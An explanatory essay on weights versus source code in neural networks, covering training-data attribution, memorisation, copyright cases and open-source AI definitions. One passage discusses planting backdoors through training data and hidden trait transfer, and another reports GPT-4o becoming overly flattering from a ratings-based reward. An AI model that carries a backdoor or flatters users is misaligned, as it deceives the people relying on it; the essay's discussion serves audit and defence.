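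He follows the weights through training. At each small step, every training example pushes the weights down the slope of its own loss, which also changes the network's output for any other input x. The size of that change depends on the example's current error and on how similarly the two outputs respond to the weights, measured by the dot product of their gradients. If the steps are infinitely small, adding all these changes to the untrained network's output gives the final output exactly. The sum of the dot products over training is the path kernel.

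For y = w·x, the dot product is simply x times the training input. Suppose training on the three pairs starts at w = 0, and measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the step size. For the input 1, where the output is w itself, the contributions are:

| Example | Contribution by time 2 | Contribution by time 20 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −0.6 | −9.6 |
| (2, 4) | −2.3 | −38.3 |
| (1, 5) | 5.4 | 50.4 |
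| Total | 2.5 | 2.5 |

By time 2 the network has practically stopped changing, but the contradictory pairs keep pushing the weight in opposite directions, so their contributions grow for as long as training continues. Both columns go with the same weight, so nobody could work out either column from the weight alone. The contributions also don't predict the effect of deleting a pair, since deleting (1, 5) lowers w by 0.5, not 50.

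Domingos showed that a deep network's output is approximately a weighted sum over its training examples, and concluded that its weights are "effectively a superposition of the training examples". The theorem is correct, but it supports less than this suggests, because different datasets can produce the same weights. If the model y = wx learns w = 2, it could have been trained on the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), or on the single pair (3, 6). The sum over examples gives the right output in either case, but the two datasets can't be distinguished from the weight alone. Computing the path kernel used in that sum requires the training data and every intermediate set of weights.

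Domingos also noted that his coefficients depend on the new input, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine. This matters because any function can be written as a weighted sum if the coefficients can change with the input. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, restated the result more carefully, pointing out that only the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine. For steps of ordinary size, they derived a version with an error term that grows with the squares of the step sizes. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed that error by following the new input's gradient along each step. In general, their result is a collection of kernel machines, one per training step. They showed that it reduces to a single kernel machine for the usual classification loss if the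 untrained network gives the same output for every input.

Domingos also concluded that deep learning may not discover new representations of its data, since it only uses the gradients of a function that people chose in advance. But training changes the weights at which those gradients are taken. The networks that learned to add on a circle developed clean waves only during training, so much of the usefulness of a kernel built from their gradients comes from what the networks learned.

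### Predicting what retraining would do

Other researchers judged attribution by whether it predicts the result of training on different data. In 2022 Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels, for which they trained hundreds of thousands of small image classifiers, each on a random part of the training set, and recorded how each one did on every test picture. For each test picture they then fitted a linear formula that predicts the outcome from which training pictures were included. This works, but it takes far more computation than training the network it explains. TRAK, which Park and colleagues published the following year, replaced most of the retraining with gradients from a small number of trained models.

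The standard test of such methods is to delete random parts of the training set, retrain each time, and measure the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A score of 1 means the method ranks all the retrained models correctly.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) did much better on this test than earlier methods. It treats the entire training run as one long calculation that starts with the weight given to each training example and ends with the loss on a test input. The chain rule, applied backwards through the run one step at a time, then gives the slope of that loss with respect to each example's weight. Because this method follows the actual path of training, it needs no Hessian and does not assume that training reached a minimum of the loss.

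In a test that deleted random sets of 1% of the training pictures for a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. In a second test, which fine-tuned Gemma-2B, an open Google language model, to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than guessing.

The method computes the slope exactly, but it still predicts along a straight line, so on the three pairs it would also give 2.08 after deleting the third. Consistent with this, its scores fell as Ilyas and Engstrom deleted more of the data, up to 20%. The method also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the dials have smooth effects, and many standard procedures must be modified to meet that requirement. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting weights, but this leaves out the effect of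 the data used in those steps.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Each test input needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. The pass takes about 15 minutes for the small image classifier. For a language model that took three months to pretrain, explaining one answer would take nine to fifteen months on the same hardware. The language-model tests all used fine-tuning runs, which are short.

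### One run or the average run

Before MAGIC, attribution methods mostly predicted how changing the training data would affect a newly trained model on average over random seeds. MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, fixes the starting weights and the order of the data to predict the effect on one particular model, and this effect can be the opposite of the average one.

The earlier network y = w1·a + w2·b shows how. If it trains on two examples, one with a = 1 and b = 1 and the other with a = 1 and b = 0, and the right answer to both is 1, then it learns w1 = 1 and w2 = 0. Its output for a = 1, b = 0 is therefore 1 whatever the seed. Without the second example, that output depends on the starting weights again. It is 0.5 if training starts at (0, 0) and 1.5 if it starts at (1, −1). If those two starts are equally likely, the average output without the example is still 1, so the example has no effect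 on average even though it changes the output by 0.5 in each run.

A developer deciding which data to buy for the next model wants to know the data's average effect across training runs, while an investigator explaining why a released model gave dangerous advice wants to know its effect in the run that produced that model. Biderman and colleagues add that data from late in training has a larger influence on a model, so attribution also depends on the order of the data, and they complain that papers on attribution often confuse the two settings. Repeating an accurate single-run method over many seeds also gives the average, but the average doesn't determine the effects in individual runs.

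### Language models and single circuits

In 2023 Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied an approximate influence function to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The most influential training passages tended to share words with the model's output in smaller models, and more often shared a theme with it in larger ones. But when the researchers swapped the order of the key phrases in a training passage, its influence dropped almost to zero, which would be surprising if the model had understood the fact in the passage.

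A year later Chang and colleagues searched a pretraining corpus of more than 160 billion tokens for the passages that influenced an 8-billion-weight model's answers to factual questions. Their method was best at finding passages that raised the probability of the answer, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that contained the fact. Some influential passages only reinforced a common name or the type of answer the question called for. The passages that most influenced an answer were therefore not necessarily the ones that stated the fact, though the two matched more closely as models grew.

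No one can retrain models of this size thousands of times to check such lists, so the evidence for them is weaker than it is for small networks.

Compilers can attach a table to a binary that shows which line of source code each machine instruction came from. Training produces no such table, but *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates part of one. It uses influence functions to trace individual attention heads in the Pythia models back to training samples. These include induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Removing or repeating a small share of the samples with the highest influence scores changed how the heads developed, while doing the same with random samples did not. Repetitive structured text such as LaTeX and XML had a large effect. These retraining experiments are good evidence that one can trace part of a network's algorithm to a type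 of data, at least for a simple part of a small model.

### A decompiler with help

Without the data, the search is much harder, since different datasets can produce the same weights. In 2021, however, a free-software programmer announced a decompiler for neural networks. From a small network the programmer had trained to recognise handwritten digits, it perfectly recovered 59,993 of the 60,000 training images.

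However, during the last pass through the data, the training program had logged how much each image changed the weights of one neuron in each layer. The slope of the loss for a weight in the first layer is the neuron's error multiplied by the input value. If the inputs are 3 and 1 and the error is 0.2, the slopes are 0.6 and 0.2, and their ratio gives the input up to a scale factor. The log therefore contained the images in an easily recoverable form, as the programmer later acknowledged in a correction.

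The weights of a published model contain only the total of all such changes. In the toy case, the overall changes of 6 and 2 are not enough to work out which inputs caused them. A developer that keeps its gradients and checkpoints can therefore recover information about the training data that someone who downloads the weights cannot.

Some training data can be recovered from the weights alone in small networks. In 2022 Haim and colleagues reconstructed recognisable training pictures from image classifiers trained on small datasets. After long training, the weights approach a weighted sum of the gradients of the examples closest to the decision boundary, so they searched for pictures whose gradients add up to the weights. Domingos's phrase about superposed examples comes closest to being literally true in this case. The search adjusts pixels a little at a time, which does not work for text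 because words cannot be changed by small amounts.

### Substitutes for the missing data

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by choosing among existing documents. The method assumes that the investigator has the original and fine-tuned models and knows the optimiser and the number of steps. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. The method labels a large collection of public text with the fine-tuned model, computes how training on each document would change the last layer of the original model, and selects documents whose combined changes point in that direction.

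They tested the selection by retraining the original model on it. The table shows the results for GPT-2 medium, with 1,000 Wikipedia passages chosen from 10,000.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | True training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, 4 classes | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories, 14 classes | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

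Training on the selected passages reproduces a good part of the skill, but the passages are not the original data. The researchers measured how far a selected dataset was from the true one in meaning. For the news task, the distance was 1.07, hardly better than the 1.11 for random passages. A selection made up entirely of true examples would have had a distance of about 0.69. The method does better when the public collection contains the true data, and the results suggest that it can sometimes identify that data.

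Ordinary decompilers also produce text that differs from the original file but compiles to a program with the same behaviour. A substitute dataset is a rougher equivalent, since it trains a model with only roughly the same behaviour. That may be enough for someone who wants to build a competing model, but it would not help someone who wants to know whether a company trained on their letters.

Narrow fine-tuning also leaves traces that people can read more directly. In 2025 Minder and colleagues ran unrelated text through a model before and after fine-tuning and computed the difference in activations on the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the model's activations as it wrote, the output resembled the fine-tuning data in format and subject. The effect appeared in models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. A language model given these traces was much better at naming the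 subject of the fine-tuning than one that could only question the fine-tuned model. The researchers suspect that the traces come from training too hard on too narrow a dataset, since mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of them. A method that works well on a laboratory model trained to have one unusual trait may therefore work less well on a commercial model.

### How much can the weights hold?

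Pretraining data is different because there is so much of it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measured the capacity of small language models by training them on random strings. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a model can do well on it only by storing it. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits of information per token. The researchers calculated how many bits a compression program would save on the training strings by using the model's predictions. As they added strings, the saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

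Estimates of this number vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits per weight, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 for small transformers that had to memorise random labels. But the conclusion hardly depends on the exact number. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens.

| Assumption | Total capacity | Capacity per training token |
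|---|---|---|
| 0.8 bits per weight | 6.4 billion bits (0.8 GB) | 0.0004 bits |
| 3.6 bits per weight | 28.8 billion bits (3.6 GB) | 0.0019 bits |
| All 32 bits of every weight | 256 billion bits (32 GB) | 0.017 bits |

At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can store one bit for every 520 tokens of training text, roughly a page of print. Even if that text could be compressed to one bit per token, far better than any known method achieves, only 0.2% of it would fit. The weights therefore cannot be a compressed copy of the training data, and no decompiler could recover all of it from them.

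It is often impossible even to confirm that a given document was in the training set. The usual test is whether the model predicts the document unusually well. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on datasets of different sizes and scored this test on a scale where 50 means guessing. The score was 96 on the smallest dataset and 55 on one nine times as large. By their formula, the test fails on an average document for all current large models, which train on at least a hundred tokens per weight. Many fine-tuning sets, however, take up less than a gigabyte, so a large model could store one whole.

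### Whole books

A model that stores an average of 0.0019 bits per token could still store many texts in full. Uncompressed text in Llama 3's vocabulary takes 17 bits per token, so a novel of 100,000 tokens takes 1.7 million bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights could hold about 148,000 such novels, if it held nothing else.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models for memorized passages from 200 books in Books3, a collection of pirated books that several companies used in training. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. To reach that threshold, the model must give each of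 the 50 correct tokens a probability of about 87% on average, which almost never happens by chance.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a later and larger model in the same family, had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Given only the opening words of the *Harry Potter* novel, it produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book. The researchers say no one fully understands why models memorise some texts and not others. Repetition is a likely factor, since famous books are copied and quoted many times on the web.

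Reproducing a text doesn't always prove that the model stored it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that states the value of 2 to the power 100, which it might have calculated. In their experiments, with duplicates removed, the share of training passages that a model could complete word for word eventually fell to the same level as for passages it had never seen. But a model couldn't calculate a novel, so one that reproduces a novel must have stored it. The weights therefore contain something like the source for a few works, and at most scraps of nearly all others.

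### Two courts

In November 2025 two European courts considered whether a model contains the works it was trained on. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no specific texts and only reflect what they learned from the data as a whole. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on the main points. It held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters and that this counts as reproduction under copyright law, even though the text exists there only as probabilities. It also held that the exception for text and data mining did not cover this reproduction. The judgment was open to appeal.

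A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite result in a case about pictures. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself during the trial, partly because the training took place outside the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible could be such a copy, but held that the weights did not store Getty's pictures and never had. In December she allowed Getty to take this point to the Court of Appeal.

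The courts applied different laws to different facts. Song lyrics are short and appear on countless web pages, and the Munich court had seen the model reproduce them. Both findings are compatible with the measurements on books, where memorisation varied by work and by model. Cooper and colleagues argue that in the United States, too, a model that has memorised a work might itself count as an infringing copy, which a court could order its owner to destroy. Their results also make it harder for authors to sue as a group, because a model may have memorised only some of their books.

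## Which form do people work on when they want to change a model?

Some free-software licences require anyone who passes on a program to offer its source code too, so they defined source code long before neural networks were in wide use. The *GNU General Public License version 3* defines it as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it" and defines object code as any other form. Under these definitions, a file of weights is one or the other.

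The definition depends on which form people would choose to change. Programmers can edit a binary directly, but hardly anyone who also had the C file would do so, which makes the C file the source. Someone who has a trained model's data, training code and weights, and wants the model to behave differently, would choose where to start based on the change they want and the cost of retraining.

### Starting from the weights

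Most people who adapt a large model start from its weights and fine-tune them. This uses the same procedure as training from scratch, with a better first guess. Suppose the model is y = w·x with w = 2.5, and its new owner wants it to triple its input. They train on the pair (1, 3) with a step size of 0.1. The weight comes within 0.05 of 3 after 22 steps when it starts from 2.5, and after 39 when it starts from 0. For a large language model, fine-tuning can take hours on one processor, while training from scratch can take months on thousands. Fine-tuning also spares people from sorting through the original data. Someone adapting an image classifier to their own photographs only has to collect new examples.

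People also merge models by averaging their weights. Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2022 that averaging several fine-tuned versions of the same model often gives a more accurate one. The shared starting point matters because separately trained models can have very different weights even when they compute the same function. In the network y = v·w·x, for example, the weights (3, 1) and (−3, −1) both triple the input, but their average is (0, 0), which always outputs 0.

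Some changes involve no training examples. In 2022 Meng and colleagues changed single facts in language models by altering one table of weights in a middle layer, making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. Cohen and colleagues later found that such edits often fail to carry over to related facts, such as which country the tower is in. The programs in *WeightCode* that repaired the "jump" commands went further, but on a small network.

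In the comments on LWN's *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* (2025), a reader called kleptog concluded that weights differ from a binary because they can be studied, modified and used to make new models, while a binary is only good for running. He thought most people would do better to fine-tune a public model than to rebuild one at great expense.

The popularity of fine-tuning is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Most companies that publish weights don't publish the training data, so people who download their models can't choose to work on the data instead. Even where the data are public, few people could afford to use them. In *Back to basics* (2025), another LWN discussion, the reader danielthompson granted that open training data gives him much the same abilities today as open weights. But he didn't want to define freedom by today's prices, since he might have more computing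 power later.

### Changes that need the data

The one-weight model also shows what fine-tuning can't do. Suppose the weight is 2.5 and its owner learns that one of the training pairs, (1, 5), was a mistake. If the other pairs were (1, 2) and (2, 4), as before, the corrected weight is 2, but if the only other pair was (1, 0), it is 0. Both sets of pairs give 2.5 when the faulty pair is included, so the owner can't work out the corrected weight from the current weight and the faulty pair alone.

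Danielthompson made a similar distinction for real models. He would remove misogyny by filtering the training data rather than by further training the finished model, but he thought further training might be enough to correct the under-representation of some group. Another reader, farnz, replied that the division may not last, because research could eventually let people make any change by modifying the weights. He cited Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic made its model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every answer. This example supports him less than he thought, because Anthropic changed the model's activations while it was running, not its weights.

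| Change wanted | Where someone with everything would probably start |
|---|---|
| A new style, or skill on a new kind of input | Weights, plus a small dataset |
| One different fact | Weights |
| The combined skills of two fine-tuned versions | Both sets of weights |
| Ignorance of a subject that survives further training | Filtered data, then training from the beginning |
| More layers | Architecture and data, then training from the beginning |

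Russ Allbery, a longtime developer of Debian, a free operating system made by volunteers, made the fullest case for the data. In a message to the project, Allbery (2025) accepted that weights are enough for some modifications but not all. He also wanted more from source code than the licence does, because he thought it should be auditable and show how people built the software. People can't tell from the weights, for example, what choices were made when labelling the data. He held to this standard even where the developer had not kept the data, because he thought source should give people more than an equal footing with the developer.

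His main practical worry was tampering. Someone who controls a small part of a model's training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to particular inputs, and a company could train its model to favour its own products. People who have the data could build tools to search for the planted examples, remove them and, for smaller models at least, retrain. Otherwise they have to reverse engineer the weights.

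This argument is strong when applied to backdoors that rely on visible examples, but weaker for traits that don't show in the text, such as the love of owls that one model passed to another through lists of numbers. Even then, an investigator with a record that a model had trained on another model's output would know where to look.

In *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), Mo Zhou, another Debian developer, proposed to settle the matter with a demonstration. Zhou planned to plant a backdoor in a toy network, on hardware no more powerful than a Raspberry Pi, and then ask people who considered the weights the preferred form to fix the network by modifying the matrices.

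### Whose preference counts?

Someone building a chatbot for a shop and someone checking a model for sabotage want different things from the same release. In a Debian discussion in early 2025, Sam Johnston (2025) started from what practitioners do when they modify models, and argued that a free release has to include the data because some of them will use it. By the same reasoning, a release must include the weights, since others use those.

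A second approach compares the user with the original developer. Sam Hartman, also of Debian, argued in *A Model Can Be a Preferred form of Modification* (2025) that training costs so much that people would often rather modify the model. But under a condition in his proposal, quoted in a reply by Mahinovs (2025), weights don't qualify if the developer has a more preferred form that isn't public. Applied strictly, this would exclude many of the models the proposal seems meant to admit. A company that refilters its pretraining text for each new version has a better form to work on than its users do, at least for changes of that kind.

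In his own proposal, Aigars Mahinovs called the training data an "intermediate build artifact" and said that the real source was "Training Data Information", a complete account of the data. On the mailing list, he asked whether anyone would really prefer to edit gigabytes of text by hand when they could adjust the settings of the script that collects it.

He is right about how people work. A developer who wants less spam in the training text changes a line in a filtering script, which then removes millions of pages. But the script needs the original text to run on, and that text may be gone, as it was when researchers tried to repeat BERT's training.

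### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It takes over the idea of a preferred form and requires three things:

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Data information | Enough detail about the data "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system" |
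| Code | "The complete source code used to train and run the system" |
| Parameters | "The model parameters, such as weights or other configuration settings" |

The data information has to describe all the training data, including any that the developer can't share, and explain how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. It also has to list the data that others can get, whether free or for a fee. The code has to include the programs that processed the data. Definitions of source code for ordinary software don't count the binary as source, but this definition includes the weights because people edit them.

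The organisation explained in *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that hospitals can't publish patient records, and that requiring all the data would limit open-source AI to the few fields where everything can be shared. During the drafting, volunteers who analysed existing systems also concluded that the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a model than access to the data did.

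The FAQ calls it a misunderstanding to equate training data with source code, because the abilities models acquire are often unpredictable. That is a good reason to doubt that data can be read like source code, but it has little bearing on which form people edit.

The definition's answer about compilers is better. An open-source program doesn't have to come with a free compiler, because compilers follow standards and any of several will work. Training code has no such standard, so the definition requires its release. The settings in training code can also change what a network learns, as they did with the bracket networks.

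Critics objected that a description of the data can't replace the data. A counter-draft, *OSAID v1RC2 STRAW*, would have required the training dataset. "Substantially equivalent" is also a loose standard. For example, the hundred fine-tuned BERTs performed almost equally well on the usual test but not on sentences with swapped subjects and objects.

The definition is still stricter than common practice. In a trial before its release, Pythia, Ai2's OLMo, Google's T5, Amber and CrystalCoder passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable legal terms, or both. ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024) quoted Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla, who welcomed the definition for requiring more than many supposedly open-source models provided.

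The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, took the stricter view that month, saying that a machine-learning application is free only if its training data and the scripts that process it also respect users' freedom. It accepted that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold data such as medical records, but it would still call the application nonfree.

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if their licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model and they publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They must still publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

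### Debian's postponed decision

Debian had to decide the narrower question of whether it could include a model in its operating system. The main section of its archive accepts only software that meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines, which require source code. In April 2025 Zhou proposed a formal resolution that a model with a free licence but without its original training data or program would not meet the guidelines and could not enter the main section (*General Resolution*, 2025). Eight developers seconded the proposal.

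Thorsten Glaser's *Counter-Proposal* (2025) was stricter. It would have required all the works used in training to be available, auditable and under free licences, and Debian to be able to rebuild the model with its own tools. The rebuilt model could differ in its exact bits if it was "effectively identical", which Glaser compared to a compiler encoding the same instruction in two ways. This would be hard to achieve even with the fixed random seeds Glaser also asked for, because rounding differences can change the outcome of training.

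Zhou also treated the output of a generative model as derived from its training data, so a program written with the help of a nonfree model could not enter the main section either. geofft (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, objected that AI coding tools were so popular that at least one Debian package probably already contained code written with them. He also pointed out that Zhou's text didn't make clear whether data that the public can read but Debian can't legally redistribute would be good enough.

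The proposal never went to a vote. Zhou withdrew it in May, saying that the community was not ready and that other developers had had too little time to prepare alternatives. Nobody had checked which existing packages contained trained models, so nobody knew what the rule would remove. Zhou sketched a program that would search the archive for files full of numbers and pass them to a person to inspect. Hartman's alternative had not attracted enough seconders, and he also withdrew it, on 8 May (Hartman 2025, *Withdrawing my option*).

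Debian's vote on AI in August 2026 was about whether its contributors may use AI tools. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), the winning option neither endorses nor prohibits them, and it beat the closest rival by 203 votes to 148. It leaves open whether a model's output derives from its training data, and none of the eight options dealt with models released without data. According to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* (2026), Debian still relies on its existing licensing rules, whose meaning Zhou had asked the project to settle.

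### What developers release and what they repair

A few developers publish everything. In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, along with the training data, the code and checkpoints from different stages of training. Someone who wants to change OLMo 3 can fine-tune the finished model, restart from an earlier checkpoint with different data, or change the pretraining text and train from scratch. Most of the best-known open models are released only as weights, so their users can only fine-tune them, sometimes with a choice between a pretrained version and one already trained to chat.

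Restarting from an earlier point is useful because post-training takes far less compute than pretraining. If a model learns a bad behavior from its reward, the developer can go back to the pretrained weights, correct the reward and train from there. The developer is then working on both forms at once, keeping the pretrained weights and changing the part of the training recipe that comes after them.

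OpenAI had to make a repair of this kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model too flattering and agreeable. It first reduced the problem with a quick change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model. When it looked for the cause, it concluded that a reward added in the update, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the reward that had been keeping the flattery in check. Programmers do much the same when they restore the last good build and then look for the fault in the source code.

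## What does the history of training explain that the finished weights do not?

OpenAI could explain GPT-4o's flattery as the result of a new reward without identifying the neurons involved. Some researchers want interpretability research to produce more explanations like this, of how training led to a behaviour or mechanism.

### A hundred lines of code

In 2019 Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording pointed out that the code for a network that learns to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines, while the trained network has millions of weights. They concluded that such networks are far easier to understand through the code that makes them than through what their neurons respond to or how those neurons are connected. They suspected the same is true of brains, and wanted neuroscientists to pay more attention to development and learning.

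The code is only 100 lines long if we leave out the data. ResNet-50, an image classifier, has about 25 million weights, which take up roughly 100 megabytes. The ImageNet photographs it is trained on take up about 140 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much. The same code, run on chest X-rays, would produce a network that can't tell a cat from a dog, so the code alone can't explain what either network can recognize.

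Lillicrap and Kording could reply that understanding a dataset doesn't require reading all of it. "A million labelled photographs of everyday things" is a short description, and it explains why the network recognises dogs and not tumours. How much a short description explains depends on how much of the data it captures. In modular addition, one rule generates every training pair, and researchers could derive the waves the network uses from the training recipe. But "6,000 pieces of insecure code" is also an accurate description, and it didn't lead experts to expect that the model would praise dictators.

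Even a short, complete rule may not explain its results. Natural selection can be stated in a sentence, but nobody could deduce the bones in a whale's flipper from it. Biologists explain those bones by working out what happened to the whale's ancestors. Researchers study training in a similar way, using checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way.

### How and why

Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist who studies how language models learn, argued for studying how models develop during training in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay for The Gradient. She calls researchers who examine only a model's final state "creationists" and compares them to the Europeans who for centuries admired small birds for their hospitality in feeding cuckoo chicks. Once people considered how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved, they could see that the small birds were being tricked.

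Biologists have a standard distinction for this, which Ernst Mayr set out in 1961. He asked why a warbler had flown south on a particular night in August. One answer, the proximate cause, is that the shortening days had prepared the bird's body for migration and a cold front had arrived. Another, the evolutionary or ultimate cause, is that warblers eat insects and would starve if they stayed for the winter, so the species evolved to leave. Both answers are correct, and knowing one doesn't give you the other.

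In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra made the same distinction between how a model works and why it works that way. Researchers might find a neuron that activates just before a model writes French, and show that increasing its activation produces more French. They would then know something about how the model writes French, but not why it has that neuron. Saphra thinks they need to know why in order to predict what the model will do in future.

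Her essay takes several possible explanations for a network's structures from evolution. A structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it was useful only earlier in training. It may have been needed before something else could develop, as light-sensitive cells were needed before eyes. It may compete with another structure, or it may be a side effect with no use. These possibilities can look identical in the finished weights.

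Gradient descent isn't evolution, as Saphra says. One difference helps people who study networks, because with enough computing power they can repeat a training run with one thing changed, which nobody can do with the evolution of whales.

### Neurons that were useful once

Many neurons in image classifiers respond much more strongly to one class of picture than to the others. It is tempting to conclude that a neuron that prefers cats is how the network recognises cats. Researchers measure this preference with a selectivity index:

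selectivity = (response to the favourite class − response to the others) / (sum of the two)

A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0.

Earlier studies had tested the importance of these neurons by switching them off in finished networks, with conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that this kind of test can't settle the question. Several neurons may do the same job, so removing one shows little, and switching off a neuron in a network trained with it doesn't show whether the network needed to learn it. They instead added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises the neurons' average selectivity, trained 20 networks with different seeds at each setting, and compared their accuracy.

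| Network and pictures | Change in selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced | Up by over 2% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times lower | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | Down by about 2% |
| All the networks tested | Increased | Down significantly |

So these networks could do without most of their selectivity, and some performed better with less of it. This doesn't explain why networks develop selective neurons.

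Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50 over 90 passes through ImageNet. The neurons' class selectivity rose sharply during the first pass. In the early and middle layers it then fell over the next few passes and settled at a lower level, but it stayed high in the last layers, which determine the predicted class. Switching off the selective neurons in the early and middle layers did more damage in the first few passes than later.

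They then penalised selectivity in those layers, starting at different times. When a strong penalty applied from the beginning, the network was clearly less accurate. When the same penalty began after any of the first five passes, the network did almost as well as one with no penalty. A weak penalty made little difference whenever it started.

Ranadive and colleagues tentatively suggest that a new network behaves almost like a linear one, so all its layers learn similar things. Early layers may pick up crude signs of each class, which later layers use as a shortcut until better features develop. The selective neurons in the finished network's earlier layers would then be left over from this stage. The researchers don't know how the early spike in selectivity helps the rest of training, and they studied only one type of network on one dataset.

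In the interview, Saphra said that preventing a network from developing these neurons improves its performance. That holds for the network trained on Tiny ImageNet, but the ResNet-50 results show that strong suppression from the start can do harm. A researcher with only the finished ResNet-50 could discover that its selective neurons matter little now, but someone had to train the network again to learn that it had briefly depended on them.

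### Structure first, then grammar

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to a language model in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They trained BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. To guess the hidden word in "She paints small ___", it helps to look at "paints" and "small", which have a direct grammatical link to it. In trained models, some attention heads specialise in one kind of link, such as adjectives to nouns or verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure.

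The attention structure was measured by how often the attention heads pick out a word's correct grammatical partner. The model's grammar was tested on pairs of sentences, only one of them grammatical, by counting how often the model gave the grammatical one the higher score. In all three training runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of this drop, and the grammar scores began to rise sharply soon afterwards.

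When one thing follows another, both may result from something else. To test for a causal link, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises or rewards strong attention between grammatically linked words. Models trained with the penalty throughout developed neither the structure nor the grammatical ability. Models trained with the reward throughout improved faster early on but ended up worse.

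When the penalty suppressed the structure, the loss unexpectedly improved sooner, at around 6,000 steps. This suggests that the model was learning another useful strategy that the structure normally crowds out. A model with the penalty for only its first 3,000 steps was better than an ordinary one for a long time afterwards, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Models did worst when the penalty ended around the time the other strategy was emerging.

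The penalty acts on the strongest attention that any head gives to a linked word, so it also makes it harder for a word to draw on its grammatical partners through any head. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs strong attention between linked words to learn grammar, but it is weaker evidence that the specialised heads themselves are essential.

Looking only at finished models would have been misleading. When Chen and colleagues compared models trained from different seeds, those with more of the structure were not better at grammar. One possible reason is that a model needs only a certain amount of it. In the models trained with the reward, grammar began to improve before the structure had finished forming. If every finished model has the amount it needs, the remaining differences between them don't show how they got there.

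### Induction heads

Biderman and colleagues call induction heads arguably the most thoroughly studied mechanism in large language models. Suppose a text mentions "Ana Novak" and, some pages later, "Ana" again. The model can predict "Novak" with two attention heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each word to the position after it. The position of "Novak" then carries a note that the word before it was "Ana".
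2. When the model reaches the second "Ana", the induction head looks for a position with that note. It finds "Novak" and raises its probability as the next word.

This works for any repeated sequence, including ones that never appeared in training. It helps with in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions.

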